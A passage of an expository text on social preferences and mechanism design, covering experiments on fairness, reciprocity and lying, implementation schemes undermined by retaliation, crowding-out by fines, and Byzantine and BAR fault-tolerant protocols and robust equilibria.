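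Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, keeping 400 while the stranger gets 750 is worth 400 − 350α, which is never more than 400. Someone who gives up 25 units and ends up 375 behind the stranger must have another motive, such as caring about the total or about the stranger. The 31% who declined to raise the stranger's payoff at no cost to themselves may have disliked falling behind, but some may have cared only about their own money and had no reason to prefer either option.

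### Answering kindness and harm

*Reciprocity* means rewarding people who treat you well and harming people who treat you badly, even when doing so leaves you worse off. *Why social preferences matter* distinguishes reciprocity from cooperation or retaliation in repeated dealings, where people expect to gain later.

Suppose two strangers each have 10 units and can either keep them or pass them to the other, which doubles the amount. The second person chooses after seeing what the first did. A second mover who cared enough about the total would pass the money on whatever the first mover had done. According to Fehr and Schmidt, second movers in experiments with this structure often pass their money if the first mover did, but almost never if the first mover didn't. Concern for the total can't explain this, but a dislike of inequality can, since passing money to someone who kept theirs leaves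 the second mover with nothing and the other person with 30.

*On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) separated reciprocity from a dislike of inequality by varying the offers available to the proposer. In each version, the proposer could keep 8 and offer 2, or choose one alternative.

| Proposer's alternative | Responders who refused the offer of 2 |
|---|---|
| Keep 5, offer 5 | 44% |
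| Keep 2, offer 8 | 27% |
| None | 18% |
| Keep 10, offer 0 | 9% |

In every row, accepting gives the responder 2 and the proposer 8, and refusing leaves both with nothing. Any theory in which people care only about the final payments must therefore predict the same refusal rate throughout. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, responders refuse if their α is above one third, which is true of 70% of them under the assumed mix of types. The actual rates were all lower and varied almost fivefold. An offer of 2 looks mean from someone who could have offered 5, and fairly kind from someone whose only other choice was to offer nothing.

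Intentions don't fully explain why people refuse offers, because 18% of responders refused even when the proposer had no alternative. In an earlier experiment by Sally Blount, which Fehr and Schmidt describe, some people refused low offers even when a random device had set them, but people demanded more when the proposer had chosen the offer.

Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter, and suggest reading α as including the wish to punish unfair treatment. This works only as long as the proposer's alternatives stay the same, so a designer can't estimate α in one protocol and apply it to another in which the operator has different options. Rabin had already modelled intentions explicitly in 1993, but his theory covers only two-player games and is harder to apply.

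Reciprocity can also sustain cooperation in groups. In a *public goods game*, each group member decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Suppose four people have 20 units each, and every unit contributed pays 0.5 to each member. A contributor gets back only half of each unit, so selfish people contribute nothing and finish with 20 each, although they would finish with 40 each if they all contributed everything. In experiments without punishment that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, 73% of people contributed nothing in the final round.

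Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let group members see each other's contributions and pay to reduce each other's earnings. About 80% then contributed everything. In the example, if one person contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, the free rider has 50 and the others have 30 each. If each contributor then spends 2.5 units on punishment, and each unit takes 3 from the free rider, everyone ends up with 27.5, which is less than the 40 the free rider would have earned by contributing. Selfish contributors would not punish in the last round, because punishing costs them money and brings nothing back. Reciprocity and a dislike of being behind can each explain why people punish, so the experiment is better evidence that such motives affect cooperation than that either one in particular does.

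### Reporting a die roll

Someone who cares only about money will falsify a report that nobody can check whenever lying pays. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the result. A report of 1 to 5 paid that number of Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters couldn't tell whether any one person had lied, but they knew that honest reports would be spread almost evenly. The 389 first-time participants in the standard version reported the following.

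| Payment claimed (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Share if everyone were honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Nobody has a financial reason to claim 0 falsely. If the 6.4% who claimed 0 were the honest people who had rolled a 6, about 39% of people were honest, since an honest person has a one-in-six chance of rolling a 6. By a similar calculation, at most 22% were people who always lie for the maximum, claiming 5 whatever they roll. Some of the others lied without claiming the maximum, since far more than a sixth of people claimed 4.

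The low claims might have come from modesty instead of honesty. To check, the experimenters let 34 people choose a payment without rolling a die, and 85% took the full 5 francs. Most people were therefore willing to take the money when they didn't have to lie.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this type, with more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For example, if the largest payment were $1 and honest reports would average 50 cents, people would take home about 62 cents on average.

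People might avoid lying because it feels bad or because they don't want to look like liars. Abeler and colleagues tested these explanations in experiments with more than 1,600 people. In one, participants drew from an urn and earned more by reporting the better of two results. When the chance of drawing the better result rose from 10% to 60%, the share who lied to claim it rose by almost 30 percentage points. This chance should not affect how bad lying feels, but it does affect how suspicious a claim looks. If 30% of those with the worse result lie, about 73% of claims to the better result are false when the chance of drawing it is 10%, but only 17% when the chance is 60%.

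People also lied less when the computer recorded their draw. Changing their beliefs about what others would report made no significant difference. Only two of the models that Abeler and colleagues examined fitted all the evidence, and both combined a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest. A reporting scheme can use both motives, for example by making false claims look suspicious, but its designers can't expect everyone to tell the truth when they would gain by lying.

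### Students, stakes and observers

Much of this evidence comes from students who volunteered for experiments, and volunteers may be unusually cooperative. Falk, Meier and Zehnder (2010), in *Did We Overestimate the Role of Social Preferences?*, tested this with records of students' donations to a university fund. Students who gave were no more likely to take part in experiments, and in a trust game non-students returned at least as much money as students did. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues later compared Norwegian students with a representative sample and found large differences in how selfish people were and which moral motives guided them. Who volunteers doesn't seem to explain the social preferences found in experiments, but student samples are a poor guide to how common those preferences are in the wider population.

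Experiments with small stakes may also overstate fairness and honesty, since both cost little when only a few dollars are at risk. Lisa Cameron tested ultimatum games in Indonesia with sums of up to 200,000 rupiah, about three months' income for the participants. At the largest sum, 57% of proposers offered between 40% and 50%, compared with 66% when the sum was a fifth as large. Responders are more sensitive to the stakes. According to Wikipedia's *Ultimatum game*, Andersen and colleagues found that people refused unfair offers less often as the sum grew. The Fehr–Schmidt formula doesn't account for this, because it predicts that a person who refuses 2 out of 10 will also refuse 2,000 out of 10,000.

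Reluctance to lie changes less with the stakes. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found little effect when they tripled the payments, and in the meta-study behaviour changed little as the largest possible gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50. Many protocols involve stakes much larger than $50.

People may also behave well because an experimenter is watching. In one version of the die-roll study, participants took their payment from an envelope of coins, sealed up the rest and dropped it anonymously into a box, so nobody could link a claim to a person. About 33% took the maximum, compared with 29% when the experimenter could make the link, a difference that was not statistically significant. But these participants still knew they were in an experiment. Bolton and Ockenfels note that social preferences had less effect when John List studied sellers who didn't know they were in one. However,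 Abeler and colleagues cite several studies in which people's die-roll reports were related to their cheating outside the laboratory.

Familiarity with the task may weaken honesty too. Among 111 people who did the Zurich die-roll experiment twice, the share claiming 4 or 5 francs rose from 52% to 77%. The meta-study, which has much broader evidence, found the opposite when people reported repeatedly within an experiment. Still, the Zurich result is a reason to keep checking honesty in a protocol that people use for years.

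### What competition hides

People in markets often appear selfish even when they are not. In another of Roth's experiments, nine proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept only the highest offer. Within five or six rounds, the responder was getting the whole sum in all four countries.

Fehr and Schmidt's model explains why fair-minded proposers would bid this high. Suppose the sum is 10, a rival has offered 6, and a proposer has α = 1 and β = 0.25. If the rival wins, the proposer gets nothing while two others share the money, and has a utility of −1.1. If the proposer offers 6.1 and wins, the utility is about 2.8. Refusing to compete would not make the outcome more equal, so everyone keeps bidding. The final price therefore can't be used to infer how much the bidders care about fairness.

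Bolton and Ockenfels compared sales to one buyer with sales to nine potential buyers on eBay, using 400 experienced traders. Each seller offered a certificate worth nothing to the seller and €20 to a buyer. With nine potential buyers, sellers earned €17.76 on average, and nearly all the auctions ended above €19. With a single buyer, they earned €7.17. The most common asking price in those sales was €10, an equal split, and buyers turned down every offer of €18 or more. eBay's own reputation system and rules were in force, so the pattern does not depend on a simplified laboratory game. However, the traders were students who knew that they were in an experiment, so the study doesn't settle doubts about whether volunteering and being observed affect behaviour.

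Competition hides people's concern for fairness only if nobody can act on it. Fehr and Schmidt predict that if the winning proposer could cancel the deal after seeing the result, responders would sometimes prefer an equal offer to a higher one, because a proposer who felt cheated might cancel. In labour markets, workers who think their wage is unfair can put in less effort. In experiments, employers accordingly offered wages well above the level predicted for selfish participants, even when workers competed for jobs, and workers who were paid more put in more effort.

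### How common each type is

The shares in the Fehr–Schmidt table are assumptions that Fehr and Schmidt chose to fit ultimatum games and then tried on other games, with mixed results. For the public goods game with punishment, the assumed mix gives a 61% chance that a random group of four can sustain full cooperation, whereas 80% of people cooperated. The economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked criticised how Fehr and Schmidt had fitted and tested the model. Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had wanted a simple theory that made quantitative, testable predictions.

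Later work estimates the types from people's choices instead of fixing them in advance. In 2019 Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk found three groups among Swiss students. About 40% cared strongly about other people's payoffs, about 50% cared moderately, and about 10% disliked being behind but were otherwise selfish. They found no purely selfish group, whereas Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that 30% of people didn't mind inequality at all. Someone who cares moderately about others may still act selfishly when generosity means giving up a lot, so the same person can appear selfish in one protocol and generous in another.

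Generosity is also a poor guide to honesty. *Do altruists lie less* (2019) sorted people by how they divided money and measured their lying with a die roll. Altruists lied less when a lie hurt another person, but they were no more averse to lying in itself. A scheme that recruits generous people to file reports may therefore get fewer false reports when lying would harm someone they can identify, but the usual amount of lying when it costs only the operator money.

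## When fines and payments provoke the wrong response

Some protocols rely on the threat of a penalty to keep selfish participants honest, so in theory nobody ever pays it. People who return harm for harm may react differently to the threat. A fine can also weaken a reason people already had for behaving well.

### Truth under threat of a fine

A buyer has ordered a good that will be worth 70 to them if its quality is high and 20 if it is low. Both buyer and seller will see the quality, but no court can verify it. They want the price to be half the value, so 35 or 10. If the price depends only on the buyer's report, the buyer will always report low quality.

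In 1988 the economists John Moore and Rafael Repullo published a scheme that avoids this problem. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues use a version with these steps.

1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". Unless the seller objects, the buyer takes the good and pays 35 or 10 accordingly.
2. The seller may challenge the announcement. The buyer then pays a fine of 25 to a third party, who offers the good at a new price, which is 75 after "high" and 25 after "low".
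3. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the new price and the buyer's fine. If the buyer refuses, the third party destroys the good and the seller also pays a fine of 25.

When the quality is high, the payoffs are as follows.

| Announcement | Seller | Buyer's reply | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Accepts | | 35 | 35 |
| High | Challenges | Refuses | −25 | −25 |
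| High | Challenges | Accepts | −30 | 100 |
| Low | Accepts | | 60 | 10 |
| Low | Challenges | Accepts | 20 | 50 |
| Low | Challenges | Refuses | −25 | −25 |

The argument that the buyer will be honest works backward from the last step. A buyer who lied by saying "low" gets 20 by accepting the new offer and −25 by refusing it, so the buyer does better to accept. The seller therefore earns 50 by challenging the lie and 10 by letting it stand. Expecting a challenge, the buyer gets 20 from lying and 35 from telling the truth. The seller has no reason to challenge a truthful "high", because the buyer would refuse an offer at 75 and the seller would lose 25 instead of earning 35.

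When the quality is low, a buyer who says so would also refuse the new offer, because the price is 25 and the item is worth only 20. The seller therefore again has no reason to challenge. Telling the truth is the only *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in which each person's plan is also best at every later point that play could reach, including those it never does.

Moore and Repullo's method can achieve almost any goal in this way, which challenged much of the theory of why firms exist and who should own what. That theory assumes that contracts can't depend on facts a court can't check, but Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that a scheme like this one makes such facts checkable. Hardly anyone uses these schemes, however, and Maskin later asked why the market had not supplied them.

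### Cheap revenge

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening address this question in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021). An earlier version, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), describes the study's design. A seller chose between low effort, which cost 30 and made a good worth 120 to the buyer, and high effort, which cost 120 and made it worth 260. High effort left the two 140 to share, compared with 90 for low effort.

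The buyer saw the value and announced a number between 100 and 300, in steps of 20. The price was 70 plus three-quarters of the announcement's excess over 100, so a truthful announcement of 260 led to a price of 190 and a profit of 70 for each player. After a challenge, the new offer was 5 above the announcement, and the fines were 250. If both players are selfish, the seller should choose high effort and the buyer should announce 260. Without the scheme, the buyer would announce 100 whatever the value, and the seller would have no reason to make an effort.

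A buyer who gets a good worth 260 and announces a value of 240 saves 15 if the seller doesn't challenge. If the seller does challenge, the buyer loses 235 by accepting the new offer and 250 by refusing it. The seller receives 495 if the buyer accepts and loses 250 if the buyer refuses. Refusing costs the buyer 15 and the seller 745, so a buyer willing to spend slightly more than 2 cents to take a dollar from the seller will refuse. The seller gets 175 by letting the lie pass, and so should challenge only if the chance of acceptance is above 57%.

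In the main experiment, 46 buyers and 46 sellers at the University of Melbourne played ten rounds, each time with a new partner (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening 2021, online appendix). Sellers chose high effort in 57% of rounds. After high effort, buyers understated the value by 20 to 60 in 54% of cases. Sellers challenged only 26% of these small lies, and the challenged buyers refused the new offer 94% of the time.

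Both sides expected this. After high effort, buyers reported 82% of the time that a seller was unlikely to challenge an announcement of 240 or would never do so. Most sellers who faced a small lie thought the buyer would probably refuse. In ten further rounds, people could opt out of the scheme, and buyers did so 58% of the time and sellers 16%.

Random error can't explain a refusal rate of 94%, since quantal response equilibrium allows at most 50% for the less profitable of two actions. Participants' answers to a questionnaire two weeks earlier also suggest retaliation. Buyers who scored above the median on the wish to punish hostile acts were about 29 percentage points more likely to tell a small lie after high effort. Buyers who know they will refuse have less to fear from a seller who can guess that they will.

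Fehr and colleagues then gave 80 other people much more thorough training. The instructions explained the other side's incentives, and everyone played six rounds against a computer that always maximised its own payoff. High effort rose to 78%, small lies after high effort fell to 19%, and sellers challenged 72% of those lies. But because of fines and destroyed goods, pairs still earned only 54.5 on average, when they could have earned 90 without the scheme.

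The counts reported by Fehr and colleagues suggest that training reduced retaliation, although they conclude that it did not. Trained buyers refused 23 of the 42 new offers (55%) that followed a small lie after high effort, so misunderstanding probably accounted for some of the earlier refusals. The remaining refusals were concentrated where refusing cost the buyer least. Buyers who had announced 240, for whom refusing cost 15, refused 15 times out of 20, while those who had announced 200, for whom it cost 55, refused 3 times out of 12.

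### Making the seller angry enough

Changing the fines or prices cannot make the original scheme safe for everyone. Fehr and colleagues prove that, whenever the price depends on the value, some mix of more and less vengeful people will lead buyers to lie. They therefore tried to use the seller's resentment.

In the new scheme, buyer and seller announce the value at the same time. If the numbers match, they trade at the corresponding price. If not, the seller immediately pays a fine and then decides whether to challenge. A challenge works as before, with a fine for the buyer and a new offer.

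The new scheme fines the seller for the buyer's lie before the seller decides whether to challenge, so challenging doesn't put that money at risk. With the old prices and fines of 250, a seller facing a false 240 now needs only a 35% chance of acceptance to make a challenge worthwhile, down from 57%. The seller also has reason to resent the buyer, whose lie led to the fine. Under the original scheme, a seller who was certain of refusal would challenge only if willing to give up at least $1.27 to take a dollar from the buyer, which is rare. Under the new one, being willing to give up 52 cents is enough.

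| Scheme | Training | High effort | Truthful announcements by buyers after high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 57% | About 37% |
| Original | Thorough | 78% | 66% |
| New | Ordinary | 70% | 75% |
| New | Thorough | 92% | Over 90% |

Fehr and colleagues credit the new scheme with high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. It beat the original at both levels of training, but the training mattered a great deal. After ordinary instructions, buyer and seller announced different numbers in 184 of 400 rounds, and the seller paid a fine each time. After thorough training, which included six practice rounds against a computer, they disagreed in 43 of 400, but few parties to real contracts get such practice.

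In theory, the new scheme may also lead both parties to report the same false value, because disagreeing immediately costs the seller money. For some levels of vengefulness, the original scheme has only truthful equilibria, while the new one also has an equilibrium in which both understate the value.

### Fear of a wrongful challenge

Before the redesign, Fehr and colleagues had tried two simpler repairs, but each gave buyers a new worry. The first cut every price by 20, so that honest buyers would earn 90 and sellers 50. Small lies after high effort fell to 16%. But in 38% of cases buyers now announced more than the good was worth, apparently because they thought a seller with the smaller share might challenge even a truthful announcement. Sellers did this in only 1 of 90 cases. When the experimenters blocked challenges to truthful announcements, the overstatements after high effort disappeared.

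The second repair kept the lower prices and cut the fine from 250 to 80. Sellers then challenged every lie after high effort, as the theory predicts. Yet buyers announced the minimum of 100 in 41% of those rounds, and almost always paid the fine and accepted the new offer. Lying this way earned them a certain 75, while telling the truth earned 90 if the seller accepted it and lost 80 if the seller challenged. Even a buyer who cared only about average earnings would prefer the certain 75 if the chance of a wrongful challenge was above 9%.

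Fear of losses made the safe option more attractive. Buyers who had earlier turned down an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10 announced the minimum 64 times and the truth 34 times. Buyers who had taken that gamble announced the minimum once and the truth 12 times.

Aghion and colleagues studied this fear separately by making revenge expensive. In their scheme, where the values were 70 and 20, a buyer who refuses after a lie gives up 45 to take 75 from the seller, or 60 cents for each dollar taken. In the main sessions, 348 students played 20 rounds each, half of them knowing the quality for certain.

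When everyone knew the quality, the later steps went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged more than 90% of lies and fewer than 5% of truthful announcements, and buyers accepted the new offer after more than 90% of challenged lies. Buyers with a high-quality good still lied over 30% of the time. A buyer who expects the seller to challenge every lie earns 20 by lying, and less on average by telling the truth if the chance of a wrongful challenge is above 25%.

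In a further session, Aghion and colleagues paid people to report their beliefs accurately. Most of the liars and most of the truth-tellers expected to earn more by lying, so much of the honesty came from a preference for honesty, not from the fines. When a modified scheme prevented sellers from challenging the announcement "high", lying fell sharply, which is good evidence that people had lied because they feared a wrongful challenge.

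Comparing the two groups of experiments helps separate the effect of retaliation from the effect of doubt about the other side's reasoning. When revenge cost about 2 cents per dollar, buyers refused nearly every legitimate challenge to a small lie, and sellers stopped challenging. When it cost 60 cents, buyers refused fewer than one in ten, so sellers kept challenging. Fear of retaliation therefore can't explain the lies that remained in the second group.

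Uncertainty about the good's value also undermines truthful reporting. In the other half of the rounds, buyer and seller each saw a signal that was right 90% or 95% of the time. Suppose everyone reports their signal honestly, and the seller challenges a buyer who reported "low". The buyer infers that the seller saw "high". Each signal is equally likely to be the wrong one, so the good is worth 45 on average, and an offer at 25 looks attractive. A seller who expects this will challenge honest buyers too, so truthful reporting is no longer an equilibrium.

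In the experiment, such signals raised lying about high-quality goods by 15 to 25 percentage points, and this lying did not decline with experience. In follow-up sessions, signals that were 99% accurate led to as much lying as signals that were 95% accurate. Parties to a real contract will rarely agree that closely about quality.

### Protocols in which nobody can hurt anybody

A designer can give participants nothing to resent and no way to retaliate, rather than adjust a protocol to a particular kind of resentment. Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences*, define a *social-preference-robust* mechanism as one that works whatever form people's social preferences take and however strong they are. They build one by making it *externality-free*, meaning that when everyone reports truthfully, one participant's payoff does not depend on the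 other's private information. Almost all standard models of social preferences imply that people act selfishly when their choice leaves everyone else's money unchanged, so if truthful reporting is best for a selfish person, it is also best for someone with social preferences.

One experiment tested how people respond to a protocol designed for selfish participants, using trade between a buyer with a high or low valuation and a seller with a high or low cost. The protocol that maximises the seller's profit when participants are selfish gives a high-valuation buyer the same payoff for telling the truth as for understating their valuation. Suppose the truth gives the buyer 4 and the seller 16, while understating gives them 4 and 6. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, α measures how much a person dislikes receiving less than someone else. A buyer with α = 0.5 values the truthful outcome at −2 and the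 other at 3, and so understates. In the experiment, a sizeable share of high-valuation buyers did understate, and other departures from truth-telling were much rarer.

Under the externality-free protocol, buyers stopped lying about their valuations, but the seller earned less from honest buyers. The protocol is worthwhile only if enough buyers would otherwise lie. Suppose half of all buyers have a high valuation, and the standard protocol earns the seller 16 from those who admit it and 6 from everyone else. If a share s of the high-valuation buyers understate their valuation, the average profit is 11 − 5s. An externality-free protocol that always earns 10 is better only if s is above 20%. In the experiment, the share who understated was below the threshold, so the standard protocol earned more even though some buyers lied.

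Bierbrauer and colleagues then removed the externality only at the points where they had seen people deviate. In theory this costs nothing if everyone is selfish, and in the laboratory the modified protocol earned significantly more than the standard one. But a designer needs to know in advance which lies people will be tempted to tell, so the method suits protocols that have already run for a while.

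The result for income tax was different. If a tax office knows that one of two people is highly skilled and the other is not, it can check their reports against each other. Thomas Piketty showed in 1993 that, among selfish people, this allows more redistribution than an ordinary tax on each person's own income. But it also means that one person's report affects the other's tax. In the experiment, people deviated from the predicted behaviour, and welfare was higher under the ordinary tax. A few socially motivated people were enough to make the ordinary tax better, a much lower threshold than in the trade problem.

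Fehr and colleagues show that if a contract for the unverifiable good avoids externalities, so that no money goes to a third party, it can only set a fixed price and let at most one side choose whether to trade. That may be enough in simple cases. If the buyer can choose to buy at 190, for example, a selfish buyer would take a good worth 260 and refuse one worth 120, so the seller would earn 70 from high effort and lose 30 from low effort. But if the buyer's value and the seller's cost can both vary, neither side can have that choice, and the contract can't reward either side for investments that benefit the other.

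### When a fine becomes a price

In 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported the best-known case of a fine that backfired. Over 20 weeks they counted how many parents collected their children late from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. From the fifth week, six of the centres charged 10 shekels, a little under $3, when a parent was more than ten minutes late. Lateness there rose for a few weeks and settled at about twice the earlier level. There was no such rise at the other four centres. The six centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but lateness stayed high.

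One explanation is *crowding out*, in which a payment or penalty displaces a motive that people already had. Suppose a parent values an extra quarter of an hour at 20 shekels, and the guilt of keeping a teacher waiting feels like a loss of 25. Without a fine, the parent comes on time. If a 10-shekel fine adds to the guilt, the total loss from being late is 35, and the parent has even more reason to be on time. But if the parent feels that paying the fine settles the matter, the guilt disappears and the parent comes late. Only a fine above 20 shekels would then deter lateness.

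The parents may also have learned from the small fine that little was at stake if they came late. Their contracts did not specify what would happen, so before the fine some may have feared a quarrel or the loss of their place. They would still have known that the consequences were mild after the centres dropped the fine. Both explanations fit the data, but they lead to different designs. A designer who thinks fines displace guilt should avoid small fines, while one who thinks they reveal mild consequences could keep a small fine if a serious sanction followed repeated offences.

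Small rewards can backfire too. In another experiment that Gneezy and Rustichini published in 2000, students who received a flat fee answered about 28 of 50 test questions correctly. Those who also earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer got about 23 right, while those who earned 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer got about 34 right.

Later evidence suggests that this is the exception. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) had nearly 10,000 people online alternately press two keys for ten minutes. People who were not paid for results averaged 1,521 points. A token rate of 1 cent per 1,000 points raised the average to 1,883, and 10 cents per 100 points raised it to 2,175. People feel no duty to press keys, so the payment had little sense of duty to displace.

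Payments are most likely to backfire when people already feel an obligation, when the amount is too small to replace that motive, and when being paid makes the behaviour seem optional or unimportant. For example, paying neighbourhood volunteers a token fee for each hazard they report could reduce the number of reports. Anonymous traders on an exchange feel little obligation to each other, so it is safer to predict that paying them for a behaviour will increase it.

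### Making a false answer a lie

A designer can use the same reluctance to behave badly that a fine can crowd out. Brown, Park and Velez (2026) tested this in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, in a case where incentives alone cannot secure the result the designer wants.

An employer has a delicate task and a routine one, and two workers who may each be a beginner or an expert. The employer wants to pay experts more and give them the delicate work, and asks each worker which they are. Under the employer's rules, a beginner's answer doesn't affect their own payoff, but claiming to be an expert always adds 2 to the other worker's. Two beginners who tell the truth earn 2 each, while two who claim to be experts earn 4 each, at the employer's expense.

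Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy here, but for a beginner, so is lying. Redesigning the protocol can't remove this problem. Repullo proved in 1985 that if truthful behaviour is an equilibrium of a protocol whatever people believe about each other, the protocol also has the equilibrium that the workers prefer. A beginner can always act as an expert would, and a beginner who loses nothing by pretending when the employer simply asks also loses nothing by pretending under more elaborate rules.

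In the experiment, 159 people at Texas A&M University acted as workers and employers. Employers made no decisions. They earned $5 if the protocol identified both workers correctly, $3 if it identified one and $1 if it identified neither. Some workers chose between "Option A" and "Option B". Others faced the same payoffs but had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert".

Beginners chose the truthful option 20% of the time when the options had neutral labels, and 65% of the time when the false option required a false statement. Sixteen of the 24 workers with neutral labels chose the expert's option in all ten paid rounds, compared with 4 of the 24 who had to type a statement. With typed statements, employers earned about $0.90 more per round than the $3.27 they earned with neutral labels, and the two workers together earned about $1 less.

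Brown and colleagues also tried a remedy from standard theory. They added a third answer, "decline to state", with rules that made lying cost a beginner $2 whenever the other worker declined. This made telling the truth the only dominant strategy. Under neutral labels, truthful answers by beginners rose only to 27%, which was not a statistically significant increase. With both typed statements and the third answer, 51% of beginners' answers were truthful.

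That comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard remedy. Hardly anyone declined to answer, so lying cost only about 5 cents on average under neutral labels, and small margins produce little compliance. Lying would have cost more if there had been a third answer that many people used.

The labels may also have affected choices in more than one way. A beginner who chooses the other sentence over "I am a beginner" is lying. A beginner can also infer from that label, but not from "Option A", which answer the designer expects. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the neutral labels and telling people which option the employer hopes a beginner will choose.

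The temptation to lie was also mild. A beginner gained nothing from their own lie and could only hope that the other worker would lie too. A worker who would earn an extra $10 by claiming to be an expert might type the sentence more readily, so a designer should test the wording with the real rewards.

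## Protocols with honest, rational and arbitrary participants

The remedies described so far require the designer to know what motivates people, whether that is money, fear of loss, resentment or a reluctance to lie. Computer scientists have developed protocols that need no such knowledge about some of the participants. These *Byzantine* participants may behave in any way, through malice, error or fault, and the protocol must still work as long as there aren't too many of them.

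### The one-third limit

The term "Byzantine" comes from a puzzle that Leslie Lamport and colleagues posed in 1982. A general sends several officers an order to attack or retreat, and some of the group, possibly including the general, may be traitors. The loyal officers must all do the same thing, and if the general is loyal, they must follow the order. A protocol that achieves this is *Byzantine fault-tolerant*.

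Many such protocols rely on voting. Suppose there are n participants, of whom at most f are Byzantine. The protocol can't wait for more than n − f votes, because the Byzantine participants may never vote. If two groups of n − f voters approved conflicting decisions, the groups would share at least n − 2f members. When n − 2f is greater than f, at least one of these shared members is honest, and an honest participant never votes for two conflicting decisions. The protocol is therefore safe if n is greater than 3f, that is, if fewer than a third of the participants are Byzantine.

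With four participants and one traitor, a decision needs three votes. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and one of those is honest. With three participants and one traitor, a decision needs only two votes, so the traitor can vote to attack with one honest officer and to retreat with the other. (The limit can be looser when everyone knows the longest time a message may take.)

The proof holds whether participants break the rules through sabotage, a broken computer or misread instructions. But it requires more than two-thirds of participants to follow the rules even if they would gain by breaking them.

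### Adding selfish participants

Designers can't easily put a limit on the number of selfish participants. Clement, Napper and colleagues point out in *BAR Games* that if cheating only requires downloading altered software, everyone might do it. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) therefore proposed the Byzantine–Altruistic–Rational (BAR) model in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*. Altruistic participants follow the protocol even when that leaves them worse off. Rational participants depart from it if and only if they gain by doing so.

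Their own protocol needs no altruists. It allows up to (n − 2)/3 participants to be Byzantine and all the others to be rational, so a group of 20 could contain 6 Byzantine and 14 rational members. It needs one more participant than the usual limit requires because of a conflict of interest. Participants take turns proposing the group's next action. If a proposer is slow, the others want to move on, but the proposer still wants its proposal accepted. The protocol therefore excludes the proposer from the steps that decide between these outcomes, and the extra participant takes its place.

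Aiyer and colleagues used the protocol to run a backup service in which people store copies of each other's files. They intended it for groups such as 30 co-workers or 500 students in a dormitory, with the larger groups split up. A selfish user would like to use other people's disks while quietly deleting the other users' files from their own. Several rules remove the benefit of doing so.

- Anyone who accepts a file signs a receipt. If they later return the wrong data, the receipt and the signed reply together prove misbehaviour, and the other members evict them.
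- If a machine fails to send a message that it owes, the machine waiting for it stops communicating until the message arrives.
- A machine that claims it never received a proposal must send a message as long as the longest possible proposal, so a false excuse saves no bandwidth.

The service made four guarantees. Users could retrieve their files for 30 days, or longer if they renewed the storage. Nobody could assemble a proof of misbehaviour against a user who had followed the rules. Nobody could exceed their storage quota without risking detection. A user whose disk failed had a limited time to rejoin and recover everything, provided they had not used up their small allowance of replacement identities. In tests, the prototype backed up 100 megabytes to ten machines in under four minutes, and the data would have survived the loss of three of them.

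These guarantees also depend on a trusted authority that controls who joins, and on rational users who gain far more from the service than they put into it and don't collude (the model counts colluders as Byzantine). Rational users must also follow the protocol when they would do equally well by breaking it. The padded excuse means that lying takes as many resources as honesty, and when the two are equal, the exponential formula for imperfect choice predicts that half of people would lie. Aiyer and colleagues argue that deviating takes effort. That is plausible for a backup program, which a user would have to alter, but not for a form in which people choose each answer themselves.

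### When one unexpected move ruins an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium ensures only that nobody gains by deviating alone. Halpern's *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) gives an example of what this leaves out. A group sits at a bargaining table, and each person gets 2 if everyone stays. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0.

Everyone staying is an equilibrium, and no group could gain by leaving together. But if even one person leaves, everyone who stayed gets nothing. Suppose there are 100 people, and each has a 1% chance of leaving arbitrarily. The chance that the other 99 all stay is 37%. Staying is worth 2 if they do, so it is worth 0.74 on average, while leaving is worth 1. A selfish person who knows this leaves, so the equilibrium collapses even if nobody has left arbitrarily. Staying is the better choice only if each person's chance of leaving is below about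 0.7%.

Halpern and three co-authors had introduced two measures of robustness in 2006. An equilibrium is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k people can gain by deviating together. It is *t-immune* if no deviation by up to t people harms the others. A *(k,t)-robust equilibrium* has both properties, so a Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust. Staying at the table is k-resilient for every k but not even 1-immune.

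The bargaining game has another equilibrium, in which everyone leaves and gets 1. Unexpected moves, however many, cannot harm a person who has left, and no coalition smaller than the whole group gains by staying. This equilibrium is robust, but it gives each person only half of what they could have had.

Other games have no robust equilibrium, and Halpern notes that existence can't be taken for granted unless k = 1 and t = 0. Suppose three people must split a sum of 10, and each proposes a split. If at least two propose the same one, it takes effect, and otherwise nobody gets anything. Everyone proposing equal shares is a Nash equilibrium, because no one person can change the result. But in any equilibrium, some pair receives at most two-thirds of the money between them and could take all of it by agreeing on a different split, so the game has no 2-resilient equilibrium.

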